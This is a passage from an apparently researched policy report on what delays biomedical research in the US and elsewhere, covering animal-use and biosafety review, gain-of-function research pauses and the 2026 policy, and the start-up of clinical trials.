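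The method works because the committee decides once, in advance, for a whole class of changes. Someone still has to check each case, but they don't need to wait for colleagues or reopen questions the committee has settled.

### Where institutions do more than the law requires

In 2018, COGR asked its 188 members which permitted shortcuts they used, and 94 replied. The table lists the shortcuts most relevant to getting a protocol approved and keeping it up to date.

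| Permitted shortcut | Institutions using it | Reasons others gave for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Let staff or a veterinarian handle small changes | 93% | The workload was manageable |
| Veterinary verification | 77% | Veterinarians did not want the job, or designated review was easier |
| Designated member review by default | 66% | Painful or varied work needed the whole committee's expertise |
| No yearly renewal where the rules did not require one | 47% | One standard for all species, a chance to catch unreported changes, software limits |
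| Approximate animal numbers | 44% | A belief that the rules required exact numbers, or objections from inspectors |
| No search for alternatives to painful procedures in species outside the Act | 24% | Equal concern for all species |
| No USDA pain categories for species outside the Act | 15% | Equal concern for all species, and less confusion |

Most institutions had already adopted the first three shortcuts in the table, which save the most waiting time. The less widely used ones mainly save paperwork. Dropping the pain categories for mice, for example, would shorten a form but probably wouldn't speed up the decision much. Institutions go well beyond the law, but removing all their extra requirements might save researchers more work than waiting time.

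A team that has to state an exact number of animals needs an amendment whenever it runs short. Some institutions process these amendments quickly, but each one can cause another delay. The Code of Federal Regulations requires a team to give only the approximate number of animals, but several institutions thought that the rules required an exact one. Two told COGR that USDA inspectors had objected to estimates, and some pointed out that the Department of Defense did not accept ranges. An institution that requires exact numbers for these reasons is guarding against a real risk of trouble.

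Other extra requirements reflect a moral choice. Many institutions refused to treat a mouse's pain as less important than a rabbit's merely because Congress left laboratory mice out of the Act. That position is reasonable, and clearer federal guidance wouldn't change it. The yearly renewals were different, because in 2018 the law still required them for species covered by the Act, and many institutions applied the same rule to every animal. The USDA's 2021 change removed much of the reason for doing so.

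COGR's members have an interest in lighter regulation, and the survey was answered by administrators, who may not notice burdens that fall on researchers. Administrators also answered NIH's later survey, which ran from June to September 2023 and was published in February 2026 as *Survey Results*. About 19% of the institutions NIH contacted responded (285 of roughly 1,470).

In the survey, administrators rated how well recent federal attempts to cut paperwork had worked. NIH's *21st Century Cures Act*, named after the 2016 law that ordered those attempts, gives the detailed results. Of the institutions under NIH's animal welfare policy, 70% used or planned to use at least one of the new optional flexibilities. While 52% of administrators found the flexibilities very or extremely effective at reducing their own workload, only 25% said the same about researchers' workload, and 40% saw no benefit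 to researchers. They gave similar answers about the USDA's changes.

Approval times improved less than administrators' workloads. A quarter of respondents reported a good or significant improvement in turnaround, 47% a minimal to moderate one and 28% none. Only 18% reported a good or significant reduction in rounds of review. These figures are impressions, since the survey did not measure approval times in days, and NIH does not report which flexibility helped. Some of the federal changes, such as giving NIH's annual report the same reporting period as the USDA's, could hardly have sped up approvals. In July 2023 NIH proposed guidance on streamlining protocol review itself, but had not finished it by April 2026.

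We therefore can't work out from either survey what percentage of the delay comes from the law. The law requires that a qualified person make the decision and that a new review take place every three years. Most of the remaining time depends on staffing, local policy and the exchange of questions and answers. A large university can complete all of this in about a month, as Illinois does.

### Time limits in Britain and the European Union

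Britain and the EU give the final decision to a public authority and set a deadline for it. In Britain, the work requires a personal licence for the researcher, an establishment licence for the building and a project licence for the programme of work. The institution's animal welfare and ethical review body first examines the project licence application, according to the University of Edinburgh. Home Office inspectors then weigh the expected harm to the animals against the likely benefits before the Home Office makes its decision.

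Section 5A of the *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* gives the Home Office 40 working days, or about eight weeks, to grant a project licence or give notice that it intends to refuse. It can extend the deadline once, by up to 15 working days, if the project is complex or spans several disciplines. The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council*, in the version in force at the end of 2020, sets the same two limits. Britain added them to its Act in 2013 and kept them after leaving the EU.

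An authority can decide before these limits. If it misses its deadline, researchers still have to wait, because the directive forbids any project without prior authorisation. By contrast, a trial submitted to the FDA can begin after 30 days if the agency has not responded.

In Britain, the review period starts only when the Home Office has a complete and correct application. The Animals in Science Regulation Unit (ASRU), which handles licences for the Home Office, allows itself another 40 working days to review an application resubmitted after a return, or 55 if the project is complex. One return can therefore extend the review from eight weeks to sixteen, plus the time the researcher takes to revise. Some returns were avoidable. In its *ASRU operational newsletter, September 2025* (2025), the unit acknowledged that inspectors had sent applications back because its questions about reusing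 animals were confusing, and said it had reworded the questions.

The unit granted 472 new project licences and 905 amendments in 2024, and ended the year with the equivalent of 8.2 full-time licensing inspectors. That is nearly 170 decisions per inspector, not counting refusals, returned applications and other licences. The unit's annual report doesn't give actual processing times. The University of Edinburgh warns researchers that applying for a project licence can take up to a year, which presumably includes writing the application and the local review.

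British researchers may lose the most time, by comparison, on amendments. In September 2025 the Animals in Science Regulation Unit was processing them within 40 days, although researchers could email to flag an urgent or very simple one. Washington University's average of 12 days includes minor staff changes, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But a British researcher has no local veterinarian who can approve a change to the licence. An EU authorisation, however, can last up to five years, which would suit the longer grants that FASEB described.

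Approval times still differ between member states despite the common deadline, which puts scientists in the slower ones at a disadvantage, according to a European Parliament summary of a review of the directive. Authorities can also save time without changing the deadline. Britain's Animals in Science Committee (2025), which advises ministers on the most contentious projects, proposed reviewing licences in groups by theme rather than prolonging individual applications. The minister responsible, Lord Hanson (2026), accepted this as the default in May 2026.

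## Biosafety review and permission for hazardous biology

An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) considers what would happen if an engineered microbe infected a technician or escaped from the laboratory. Its members read the researcher's account of the organism, the genes to be changed and the planned procedures. They then set one of four containment levels and check that the rooms, equipment and training meet it. The levels range from 1, where people handle harmless microbes on an open bench, to 4, where they often wear suits with their own air supply inside a sealed laboratory.

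### Approval, notice or neither

The NIH Guidelines sort experiments with engineered genetic material by risk, and the category determines whether the researcher has to wait. A summary by Middle Tennessee State University (2026) lists the most restricted work. Researchers who want to give a microbe a drug resistance it isn't known to acquire naturally need approval from both the director of NIH and the local committee. Work with genes for exceptionally potent toxins needs approval from the committee and NIH's science policy office.

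The next category down covers experiments that need only the local committee's approval, such as testing engineered microbes in live animals at containment level 2 or above. Nova Southeastern University gives examples of the two lightest categories. A laboratory that creates a strain of engineered mice needing only level 1 containment must notify the committee when it starts, but doesn't have to wait for an answer. Buying engineered mice is exempt. However, according to Carnegie Mellon University, an experiment loses its exemption if it also involves a human gene transfer or one of the drug resistance or toxin experiments above.

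Universities can make researchers wait when the NIH Guidelines do not. The University of Mississippi requires its committee's approval before even exempt experiments begin, while Kennesaw State University's *Classification Summary Page for NIH Guidelines* (2021) requires researchers to register them.

Turnaround times are much harder to find for biosafety committees than for ethics boards or animal committees. Biosafety review was among the longest side reviews at the University of California, but Caligiuri and colleagues measured how long trials that needed it took to get ethics approval, not how long the biosafety committee took.

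The rules do cause one kind of delay, because biosafety committees can't yet delegate a decision to one member. An application that needs approval has to wait for a meeting. For the gene therapy mice, one member of the animal committee could approve the injections on any working day, but the team would still have to wait for the biosafety meeting.

### NIH's plan to replace the Guidelines

In September 2025, NIH announced that it would modernise its biosafety rules, and on 19 August 2026 it published a draft policy. The draft would allow delegated review but also cover more kinds of research. The table compares the current rules with the draft.

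| Type of work | Current Guidelines | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered microbes that need level 2 containment or higher, tested in animals | Full committee approves first | Full committee approves first |
| Creating engineered rodents that need only level 1 | Notice when work starts | One member or a small group approves first |
| Unmodified microbes that cause human disease, moderate risk | Not covered | One member or a small group approves first |
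| Unmodified microbes that cause human disease, high risk | Not covered | Full committee approves first |
| Minor changes to approved work | No delegated approval | One member or a small group approves first |

Delegation should shorten the wait for low-risk work and minor changes, because the reviewer could act without a meeting. But the draft has no category for work that requires only notice, so some laboratories that can now start at once would have to wait for a reply. NIH's rules would also, for the first time, require a biosafety committee's approval for studies of natural pathogens that don't alter them, although some universities probably require it already.

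Two provisions would also make researchers wait for NIH itself. No covered research could take place at an institution until NIH had approved the institution's written assurance that it would follow the policy. Each assurance would last up to four years. And if scientists found a new virus for which federal guidance didn't recommend a containment level, the local committee couldn't approve experiments on it until NIH had set one. NIH commits to reviewing requests for lower containment "in a timely manner", but the draft sets no deadline. In an outbreak of an unknown disease, waiting for NIH could therefore delay the first laboratory experiments.

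The new policy would take effect six months after NIH published a final version. Even if NIH had published it the day after comments closed in October, the current Guidelines would have stayed in force until April 2027.

### Why a gene therapy trial needs two committees

The ethics board protects the patients in a trial, and the biosafety committee looks at the risk to the people around them. A patient in a gene therapy trial can read about the risks and refuse to take part. The nurse who prepares the injection and the child who shares a bathroom with the patient haven't agreed to anything, but a virus that the patient sheds might reach them.

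Until 2019, a trial could also need review by NIH's national advisory committee before the first participant enrolled, according to the University of Alabama at Birmingham's summary of the old rules (2018). NIH had put that review ahead of the local one in 2000, the year after a patient died in a gene therapy trial.

When NIH ended national review, it told institutions that their local biosafety committees still had to approve each trial. Ethics approval also remained compulsory, because federal rules on human research require it separately. Few protocols still qualified for national review by then, so the change can't have saved much time for the typical trial. It mattered more for the few unusual trials that would otherwise have waited for the national committee.

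The 2026 draft would narrow the local review a little. The full committee would have to approve a trial if the product can shed, replicate or insert itself into the genome, or if it is given in an unusually risky way, such as by spraying it into the air. The committee could end its oversight after the last participant's final dose, though the ethics board may need to follow the patients for years.

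### Dangerous agents and the buildings that hold them

A biosafety committee can approve an experiment only if the laboratory is allowed to possess the organism and has a suitable room for it. For the most dangerous organisms, meeting these conditions can take much longer than the committee's review.

The Federal Select Agent Program, run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture, regulates a list of germs and toxins that includes the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. An institution must register before holding any of them. The FBI checks the background of everyone who will have access, and federal inspectors examine the laboratory and its security plan. A registration lasts at most three years, and the institution must apply to amend it before adding an agent or a room. The regulations set no deadline for the government to grant a registration.

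A laboratory that wants samples from abroad also needs an import permit. The CDC issues permits for agents that cause disease in people, and the Department of Agriculture issues them for agents that threaten livestock. The CDC may inspect the laboratory before deciding. If a new virus appears overseas, an American team may need a permit before it can receive its first sample, even if it already knows what to test.

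Building a high-containment laboratory is slower still. Engineers have to show that air flows inward, that filters clean the outgoing air and that the decontamination systems work, and federal guidance calls for repeating the tests every year. Public opposition can add to the delay. In 2003, NIH awarded Boston University a grant for a laboratory with level 4 rooms, and builders finished it in 2008. Level 4 research began there ten years later, in 2018, after lawsuits, new risk assessments and many permits. Boston is an extreme case because the building stands in a densely populated part of the city.

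A team can avoid most of this wait by working in a laboratory that is already built and registered. The wait therefore mainly delays newcomers, but it affects everyone when an emergency creates more work than existing laboratories can handle.

### Pauses with no end date

In all these procedures, a researcher can apply and eventually get an answer, but during a pause there may be nobody to apply to. The US government and scientists have repeatedly paused research that might make pathogens more dangerous. This is often called gain-of-function research, though the term literally covers far more. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) defines it as any genetic change that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability, which would include engineering yeast to make a medicine.

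The first of these pauses was voluntary. In 2011, scientists announced that they had made a version of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. In January 2012, leading flu researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days so that governments and the public could discuss it, but the pause lasted a year. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reported that in February 2013, the month after the pause ended, the US government published two documents setting out new rules.

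In October 2014, the White House began the second pause by stopping new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. The pause ended 38 months later, in December 2017, when the health department adopted a system for reviewing such projects case by case.

Working faster wouldn't have ended that pause any sooner. Suppose two teams had started planning the same affected experiment in October 2014, one taking six months and the other finishing in an afternoon with an AI system. The slower team would then have waited 32 months for the pause to end, while the faster team would have waited 38 months. Neither could have started the experiment with new federal money before December 2017, and both would then have joined the same queue for review.

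A pause lasts until officials agree on new rules. Carrie Wolinetz, a former head of science policy at NIH, told a Senate committee that policymaking seldom moves as quickly as science, though she was arguing that US oversight had evolved as new threats emerged (Wolinetz 2024).

### The order of May 2025

In May 2024, the White House issued a broader policy on research with dangerous pathogens, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. COGR warned that it would vastly expand the number of agents and experiments that needed review and place substantial new burdens on institutions. On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to replace the policy and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. Two days later, NIH set aside its instructions for the 2024 policy and stopped accepting new applications for such research, according to its *Implementation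 Update* (2025).

In June, NIH (2025) told grant holders to check all their work against the order's definition by the end of the month and said it would accept no requests for exceptions. By late July, NIH had suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among them and reported that NIH's deputy director had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension.

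The White House had promised new restrictions within a few months. By September 2025, the deadlines had passed without a new policy (Reason, 2025). The policy came out in late July 2026, more than fourteen months after the order.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that it classes as dangerous gain-of-function work. The ban covers any experiment that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven listed outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment. If an experiment has only the potential to lead to such an outcome, an independent national body must first review it and advise the funding agency. That body should advise within 90 days "to the extent practicable", or within 30 days for emergencies and national security.

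The 90 days is only a target, unlike the FDA's 30 days for a trial application, so if the national body misses it, the researcher must keep waiting.

The policy also didn't end the suspension. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept flagged projects on hold until NIH had set its own requirements. Agencies had until 18 October 2026 to create the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions. In September, the biosafety specialists David Gillum and Rebecca Moritz were still collecting other researchers' suggestions for that guidance, according to Pandora Report's *Syria’s Chemical Weapons Legacy, US Dual-Use Oversight & WHO Biorisk Education* (2026).

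A project that NIH suspended in July 2025 would have been idle for about sixteen months by the November deadline, and might have to wait longer. Universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up internal review groups of at least five experts, who must help write a full risk assessment before the national body sees the project. If a university used all of that time, wrote the assessment instantly and then waited 90 days for the national review, the advice would arrive in mid-April 2027, about 21 months after the suspension. AI might help write the assessment, but it can't create the review body or make its advice arrive sooner.

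Only federally funded research has to stop. Institutions that receive no federal funding are "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight, and the government says banning all such research would need a new law.

### Is the delay the purpose?

Supporters of the restrictions think the delay is justified because an accidental pandemic can't be undone. They would rather settle the rules before anyone does the experiment, even if that takes years. When the order was signed, the NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, argued that a leak from such research could start a pandemic and that the public should be able to refuse the risk. The H5N1 researchers had also chosen to stop their work to give people time to debate it.

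Some independent experts share the concern. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for tighter oversight, cautiously welcomed the 2025 order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Experts who assessed the 2024 policy had earlier called the existing US restrictions "insufficient to ensure safety and security", in another article from the school.

Critics mostly object to how much harmless work the restrictions cover. Treatment Action Group argued that most of the suspended tuberculosis projects used common techniques to learn how the bacterium already resists antibiotics or evades the immune system, and that some were trying to weaken it. It also cited a *Washington Post* report that NIH's deputy director had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies to the list after the agency's own reviewers had judged them safe. If that report is accurate, caution is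 a weak reason for suspending those studies. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, so delaying research on it also does harm.

The 2026 policy hasn't settled the argument. The American Society for Microbiology's *ASM Statement on USG High-Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026) called the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research ambiguous. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quoted Lipsitch as saying officials could apply the policy in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy was meant to discourage infectious disease research in general.

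Vague wording in the rules could lengthen the wait. Researchers must declare in writing whether their work might qualify, and an institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The national body may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations that say a project doesn't qualify. A cautious university has good reason, then, to declare that doubtful projects might qualify, which would put more harmless projects in the same queue as dangerous ones. Clear examples of what doesn't count would shorten the queue without weakening the ban.

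### Official concern about AI

The 2026 policy applies to organisms designed with AI once someone proposes to make them in the laboratory. It doesn't cover purely computational research unless that research involves a country or organisation on the government's list of concern. The White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments that combine AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) noted that the policy alludes to the risks of AI but doesn't call for a ban on its use in hazardous projects.

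The definition of a "novel" agent in NIH's draft biosafety policy mentions organisms that scientists create using synthetic biology together with AI. If federal guidance doesn't recommend a containment level for such an organism, NIH would have to set one before the local committee could approve the work. AI could therefore increase the number of experiments that need federal permission by helping researchers design more organisms that existing guidance doesn't cover.

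In September 2026, Pandora Report described a disclosure by the AI company Anthropic that researchers had tried to use its Claude models to plan experiments on bird flu and other pathogens. Some security experts found the cases alarming, but the virologist Kristian Andersen thought that much of the work resembled ordinary virology. The experts disagreed about where the danger begins, much as they do over the 2026 policy.

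## Starting a clinical trial: the regulator, the contracts and the hospitals

US law gives the FDA 30 days to stop a new drug trial before it starts. Sponsors usually spend far longer preparing the application, and months more getting hospitals ready to treat the first patient.

### From the first meeting to the application

The trial application (IND) has three main parts: how the sponsor makes the drug and keeps every batch consistent, what the drug did in animals, and the trial protocol. For the gene therapy team, the first part covers how it grows the virus, removes contaminants and measures the dose.

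Before applying, the sponsor often waits up to 60 days for a pre-IND meeting with the FDA. Nguyen notes in *An Express Lane To Clinical Testing* that sponsors get only one such meeting, typically when the application is nearly complete. The meeting has to cover the manufacturing, the animal studies and the trial, and the FDA's advice isn't binding. A team may therefore learn late that it needs another animal study, or that it paid for one it could have skipped.

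HHS cites no source for its average of 380 days from the meeting request to the application, but the figure probably comes from the FDA's own records. The FDA's legal 30-day waiting period brings the total to 410 days, so the process would be only about 7% shorter if the FDA answered every application on the day it arrived. Even a full 60-day wait for the meeting is less than a sixth of the 380 days.

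### Why sponsors prepare more than the FDA needs

A phase 1 trial is usually a drug's first test in people, and at that stage the FDA mainly wants to know whether the participants will be safe. Many sponsors submit much more than the FDA needs to judge that. HHS says some companies, for example, submit more than six months of data on how well a drug keeps in storage, when the FDA recommends only enough to cover the planned length of the trial. Others describe the process they would use to manufacture the drug for sale, or identify every trace impurity in it.

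Sponsors do this because they fear a clinical hold. Under federal rules, the FDA can put a phase 1 trial on hold if it would expose people to an unreasonable risk, if the doctors running it aren't qualified, or if the application contains too little information to judge the risks. It can't put a trial on hold because the application contains too much information, so a sponsor that is unsure what the FDA wants has a reason to add more.

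The extra work can be sensible. For example, if another animal study takes two months and a hold would delay the trial by six, the study saves time on average when it lowers the chance of a hold by more than 33 percentage points. A small company might do the study for a smaller reduction, because a hold can drive away the investors it depends on.

The FDA accepts part of the blame. In its *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026), Karim Mikhail, acting head of the FDA's centre for biological products, wrote that existing guidance wasn't written specifically for phase 1 trials and leaves sponsors uncertain about what the agency needs. Clearer guidance would make the extra study in the example above look less useful, and wouldn't require a change in the law.

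According to FDA (2026), companies can save 6 to 12 months by producing only the data that a first trial needs. The agency gives no calculation for this estimate, and a company that already knows the requirements would save nothing. Some of the work would only be postponed, since a drug that does well in phase 1 will eventually need long-term storage data and a full-scale factory process. But most drugs that enter trials fail, and sponsors would never have to do the postponed work for those. For the drugs that succeed, they could do it during the first trial.

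Some of this preparation also takes a fixed amount of time. Collecting six months of storage data takes six months, even if AI designs the tests and writes the report in an afternoon. If the sponsor learned that four weeks of data would be enough, it would save about five months.

### Getting a hospital ready

The sponsor must also open the trial at each participating hospital, or site. The sponsor and the hospital first sign a confidentiality agreement so that the hospital can read the protocol. The sponsor then checks that the hospital has suitable patients and staff, often by visiting, and sends a draft contract and budget.

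Several hospital departments then prepare for the trial. Billing staff do the coverage analysis, which determines what goes into the budget. The pharmacy checks that it can store and prepare the drug, and the laboratory checks that it can handle the samples. Research coordinators and nurses learn the protocol. Once the ethics approval, the drug-shipping paperwork and the contract are complete, the sponsor can activate the site, which means allowing it to enrol patients. The hospital still has to find a patient who qualifies and agrees to take part.

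Some of these steps have to happen in order. Hunter, Willson and colleagues point out in *Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials* (2024) that the two sides must agree on a budget before they can complete the contract and the consent form. But staff can draft the ethics application during the budget talks, and coordinators can train while they wait for the ethics board. At two of the four hospitals in that study, the ethics review and the preparations for enrolment often began long after the contract and budget talks had finished.

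A small hospital department can delay a whole trial if other reviews have to wait for its approval. At King Fahad Medical City in Riyadh, the pharmacy and the laboratory used to have to approve a trial before the ethics board could receive it. In 2016 the hospital agreed deadlines with all three and let them start at the same time. *Streamlining and cycle time reduction of the startup phase of clinical trials* (Abu-Shaheen, Al Badr and colleagues, 2020) reports that the average time from the confidentiality agreement to ethics approval fell from 24.8 weeks to 13.5. The study compared only eight trials before the change with five after it, and the difference was not statistically significant, so it may have been due to chance.

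### How long the hospitals take

*Invisible Barriers to Clinical Trials* (Dilts and Sandler, 2006) examined why cancer trials took so long to open at Vanderbilt University's cancer centre and three community practices linked to it. The team used archived dates for more than 200 protocols and found that ethics review was faster than both scientific review and contracts, according to the trade article *Challenging conventional wisdom that IRBs delay clinical trials* (2009). When David Dilts, a management researcher at Vanderbilt, began looking into the delays, almost everyone told him that the ethics board was to blame.

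Goyal and colleagues also timed each step at the hospitals and clinics in their nine heart trials, which Duke University coordinated. Hunter and colleagues followed a small company testing a monitoring device at four American children's hospitals. The table compares the three studies.

| | Vanderbilt cancer trials | Nine heart trials | Four children's hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 2001–2005 | Enrolment began 2004–2012 | Published 2024, partly during the pandemic |
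| Period covered | Opening a trial | Site receives the protocol to first patient | First contact to first patient |
| Total | 171 days (median) | 255 days (median) | 64 weeks (mean) |
| Ethics review | 47 days | 132 days, including paperwork for shipping the drug | 42 weeks at the first hospital, about 4 at each later one |
| Contract | 78.5 days | 143 days | 41 weeks |
| Another slow step | Scientific review, 70 days | Finding a patient after activation, 66 days | Budget, 36 weeks |

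The times in each column don't add up to the total, because many of the steps overlap. At the children's hospitals, the contract and the budget took a combined average of 77 weeks, but the whole process took 64. In the heart trials, ethics approval took 132 days and the contract took 143, but the median site was ready to enrol after 171.

The heart trials give the best evidence of how long American sites take after FDA clearance. The 255 days do not include the FDA's 30, because the agency had cleared the protocols before the sites received them. The fastest tenth of sites took a median of 106 days to enroll a patient. For the separate steps, the fastest tenth took a median of 34 days for approvals and 31 for contracts. The slower sites were working on the same nine trials, so differences between drugs or protocols cannot explain most of the gap. Luck may explain some of it, since a site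 that was fast in one trial might be slow in the next.

These were large, late-stage trials that began at least fourteen years ago, so a first trial of a gene therapy at one hospital might go quite differently. The children's hospitals are an even weaker guide to the typical drug trial, because the pandemic slowed two of the four, the company had only about a dozen people, and hospitals tend to take longer over contracts for devices than for drugs. But the study of them shows in more detail what the hospitals and the company argued about.

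### Are the ethics boards or the contracts to blame?

Dilts thought researchers blamed the ethics board because they had to answer its comments themselves, while the lawyers negotiated the contract without them. His team counted more than 110 steps in opening a Vanderbilt trial and judged that only half of them added value. Less than a third of the ethics board's steps did. Dilts gave the example of research office staff who might spend a day making 25 paper copies of each protocol when they could have emailed a file.

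Norman Goldfarb, who edited a journal on running clinical trials, disagreed with Dilts about the boards. He cited figures for one month in 2007 from Quintiles, a company that runs trials for sponsors. At sites with a local ethics board, the regulatory work took 157 days and the contract took 121, compared with 44 and 28 days at sites with a central board. Regulatory work took longer in both groups, but Goldfarb warned that each process affects the other. A hospital has no reason to hurry its contract when it has just missed an ethics meeting, or its ethics application when it expects the contract to be slow.

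The heart trials support both men to some extent. At about half of the sites, the contract was finished first and approval took a median of 30 more days. Where approval came first, the contract took another 46 days. A reform that speeds up only one of these steps would therefore help only some sites.

These figures also suggest that central ethics boards may not account for all of the time saved at sites that use them. In the heart trials, sites with a central board got approval 87 days sooner (a median of 78 days against 165) and enrolled their first patient 88 days sooner (199 against 287). If the board were the only difference, the second gap should have been smaller, because contracts would still have delayed many sites. The sites with central boards were probably quicker at contracts too, as they were in the Quintiles figures. A small private clinic, for example, may use a central board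 and also have fewer lawyers and departments to consult. A large university hospital that switched to a central board would still have to get its contracts through its own lawyers and departments.

### Why a negotiation can outlast every review

An ethics board decides by majority vote and the FDA has a deadline, but two institutions have to agree on the contract to run a trial at a hospital, and neither has a deadline. If they disagree about one clause, the trial can't open there, even if every reviewer has approved it.

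*Expert Meeting on Site Metrics for Study Start-Up* lists the contract clauses that repeatedly cause disagreement, including those on injuries, inventions, publication and confidentiality. It comes from the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI), a public-private partnership that studies how to run trials better. Wording varies considerably between sponsors, so a hospital's lawyers have to read each new contract closely. A careless clause could leave the hospital paying for a patient's injuries or stop its doctors from publishing negative findings about a drug.

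At one of the children's hospitals, the main obstacle was how long the company could keep patients' data. The company wanted to keep it permanently, with names removed, but the hospital at first allowed only a temporary transfer, which would have made the data much less useful. None of the four hospitals accepted the company's draft contract unchanged, and in two cases the company used the hospital's own version to avoid more rounds of changes and legal fees.

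Sites and sponsors also argue about budgets. Sites often told CTTI that sponsors underpaid them for their time, while sponsors complained about overheads and other charges they hadn't planned for.

The incentives probably make the delays worse. A hospital may blame its lawyer years later for accepting a bad clause, but another month of delay mostly hurts the sponsor and patients who don't yet know that the trial exists. CTTI heard that motivation matters, for example when a hospital is keen to join a trial of a potential blockbuster drug.

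Some of these negotiations fail. *Tufts CSDD-goBalto Site Selection Market Research (START II)* (Harper, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of sponsors and the companies that run trials for them, conducted by the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, a university research group. Respondents said that about 11% of the sites they chose never became active, and budgets and contracts were the main reason in about half of those cases. Start-up took an average of 35.6 weeks at new sites, compared with 25.7 at sites the company had used before. A sponsor can therefore save about ten weeks by returning to a hospital it has already used, although this makes it harder for other hospitals to get trials.

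### What standard contracts have achieved

Two institutions that often work together can sign a master agreement, which settles most of the legal terms once and leaves only the details of each trial to discuss. In *Observational study of contracts processing at 29 CTSA sites*, Kiriakis, Gaich and colleagues (2013) found that contract negotiation took an average of 55 days at 29 research institutions in an NIH programme. Bernard, Harris and colleagues (2018), in *A collaborative, academic approach to optimizing the national clinical research infrastructure*, cite the same data as showing that a master agreement could cut this to 22 days.

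A new pair of institutions might not save the full 33 days. Institutions tend to sign master agreements with partners they already trust, and those negotiations would probably have been faster anyway. The 55 days also covered only the legal terms. The average contract took 103 days to be fully signed, so about seven weeks passed after the two sides had agreed on the wording. They may have spent that time settling the budget or waiting for ethics approval, which a master agreement doesn't speed up.

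Institutions that have never worked together can use a standard contract instead. Lawyers and contract officers from 25 research institutions spent two years writing one, the Accelerated Clinical Trial Agreement, with advice from drug companies. By 2018, more than 300 organisations had accepted its terms. Hunter and colleagues cite a later evaluation that found the agreement saved more than six weeks of negotiation.

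The heart trials suggest that cutting those six weeks from contracting would have brought activation forward at only about half the sites. At the rest, the contract was already finished before the approvals, so a faster one would have saved no time. Where the contract came last, it was finished a median of 46 days after the approvals, so more than half of those sites, or at least a quarter of all sites, would have been activated the full six weeks earlier.

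The standard contract is optional, and each side may prefer its own. Drug companies dominated the industry side of the group that wrote it, so it may not cover the particular concerns of device makers. Some hospitals require their own wording on subjects such as patient data. A standard contract also doesn't settle the price. CTTI's working group concluded that streamlining budgets would be more feasible than streamlining contracts and could have a greater effect.

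Bernard and colleagues describe their NIH-funded Trial Innovation Network, which tries to address all of these problems together, on the theory that removing one bottleneck only shifts the delay to another. It offers a shared ethics board, standard contracts, and help with budgets and recruitment. By the end of its first year, the network had received 113 requests for help but had no results yet on whether trials started sooner.

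### Where the "13 months" comes from

As part of its case for reform, HHS says that ethics approval, contracts and other requirements can take up to 13 months after the FDA's review, but its source doesn't seem to support that figure.

It cites *Assessing Study Start-up Practices, Performance, and Perceptions* (2018), a paper from the Tufts survey of more than 400 companies. The paper reports that the whole start-up process takes an average of five to six months, beginning when the sponsor looks for suitable sites.

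The 13-month figure probably comes from an older Tufts study. *'START' (Start-up Time And Readiness Tracking) Study* (Mathias, Lamberti and Getz, 2012) collected dates from drug companies for 105 trials that finished enrolling between 2008 and 2011. Academic institutions took an average of 13.0 months to enrol their first patient. *Benchmarking the Study Initiation Process* (Lamberti, Brothers and Manak, 2013) published the results. It has the same lead author as the 2018 paper and appeared in the same journal, so it would be easy to cite the wrong one.

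If this is the origin, HHS has changed what the number means. The older study measured from the sponsor's first visit to the site, which could be well before the FDA cleared the trial. The 13 months is an average for academic institutions worldwide, and it seems to leave out phase 1 trials, the HHS plan's main focus. North American sites of all kinds averaged 7.4 months, and group medical practices averaged 7.2. Phase 1 trials averaged 6.5 months, but across only about 27 sites.

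Thirteen months is therefore longer than the usual American delay but shorter than the longest, because the contract alone took more than 21 months at the slowest site.

Other writers have since made the claim stronger. Nguyen writes that the time from the pre-IND meeting to the start of a phase 1 trial "frequently balloons to two full years". That is roughly the sum of the 380 days and the 13 months, but HHS had called the 13 months an upper limit. HHS also wrote that "some data" put activation times well above 160 days, compared with a recommended 90 for cancer trials. Chew and Hauke, in *Beyond The IND Clock*, restated this as activation "routinely" taking more than 160 days.

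HHS is still right that hospitals take much longer than the FDA's 30 days. The median of 255 days in the heart trials is a better figure to use, because it comes from records at North American sites and counts only the time after the FDA's review. However, those trials were older and larger than the ones HHS most wants to speed up.

It is also unclear whether the delays are getting longer. Tufts CSDD's *First Comprehensive Clinical Site Initiation Benchmark* (2018) put start-up at 31.4 weeks, a month longer than ten years earlier. In the heart trials, the median fell from 267 days for those that began in 2004–2007 to 237 for those that began in 2008–2012. The Tufts figure comes from a survey of companies and the heart data from one coordinating centre, so neither establishes the trend for the whole country.

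### What Operation TrialBlazer would change

HHS published its Operation TrialBlazer plan on 22 June 2026. Most of the plan needs no new law or regulation, because it concerns what the FDA tells sponsors and how it works with them. The table shows the parts that most affect how soon a trial can start.

| Proposal | Intended effect | New rule needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages and a telephone line on phase 1 requirements | Sponsors stop preparing data they don't need | No, both were running by June |
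| Guidance on animal studies | Fewer animal tests before the first trial | No, but several documents are still drafts |
| Reuse of data from similar gene therapies | Less repeated testing | No, the FDA has issued draft guidance |
| Expedited IND pilot | Better applications and earlier ethics review | No |
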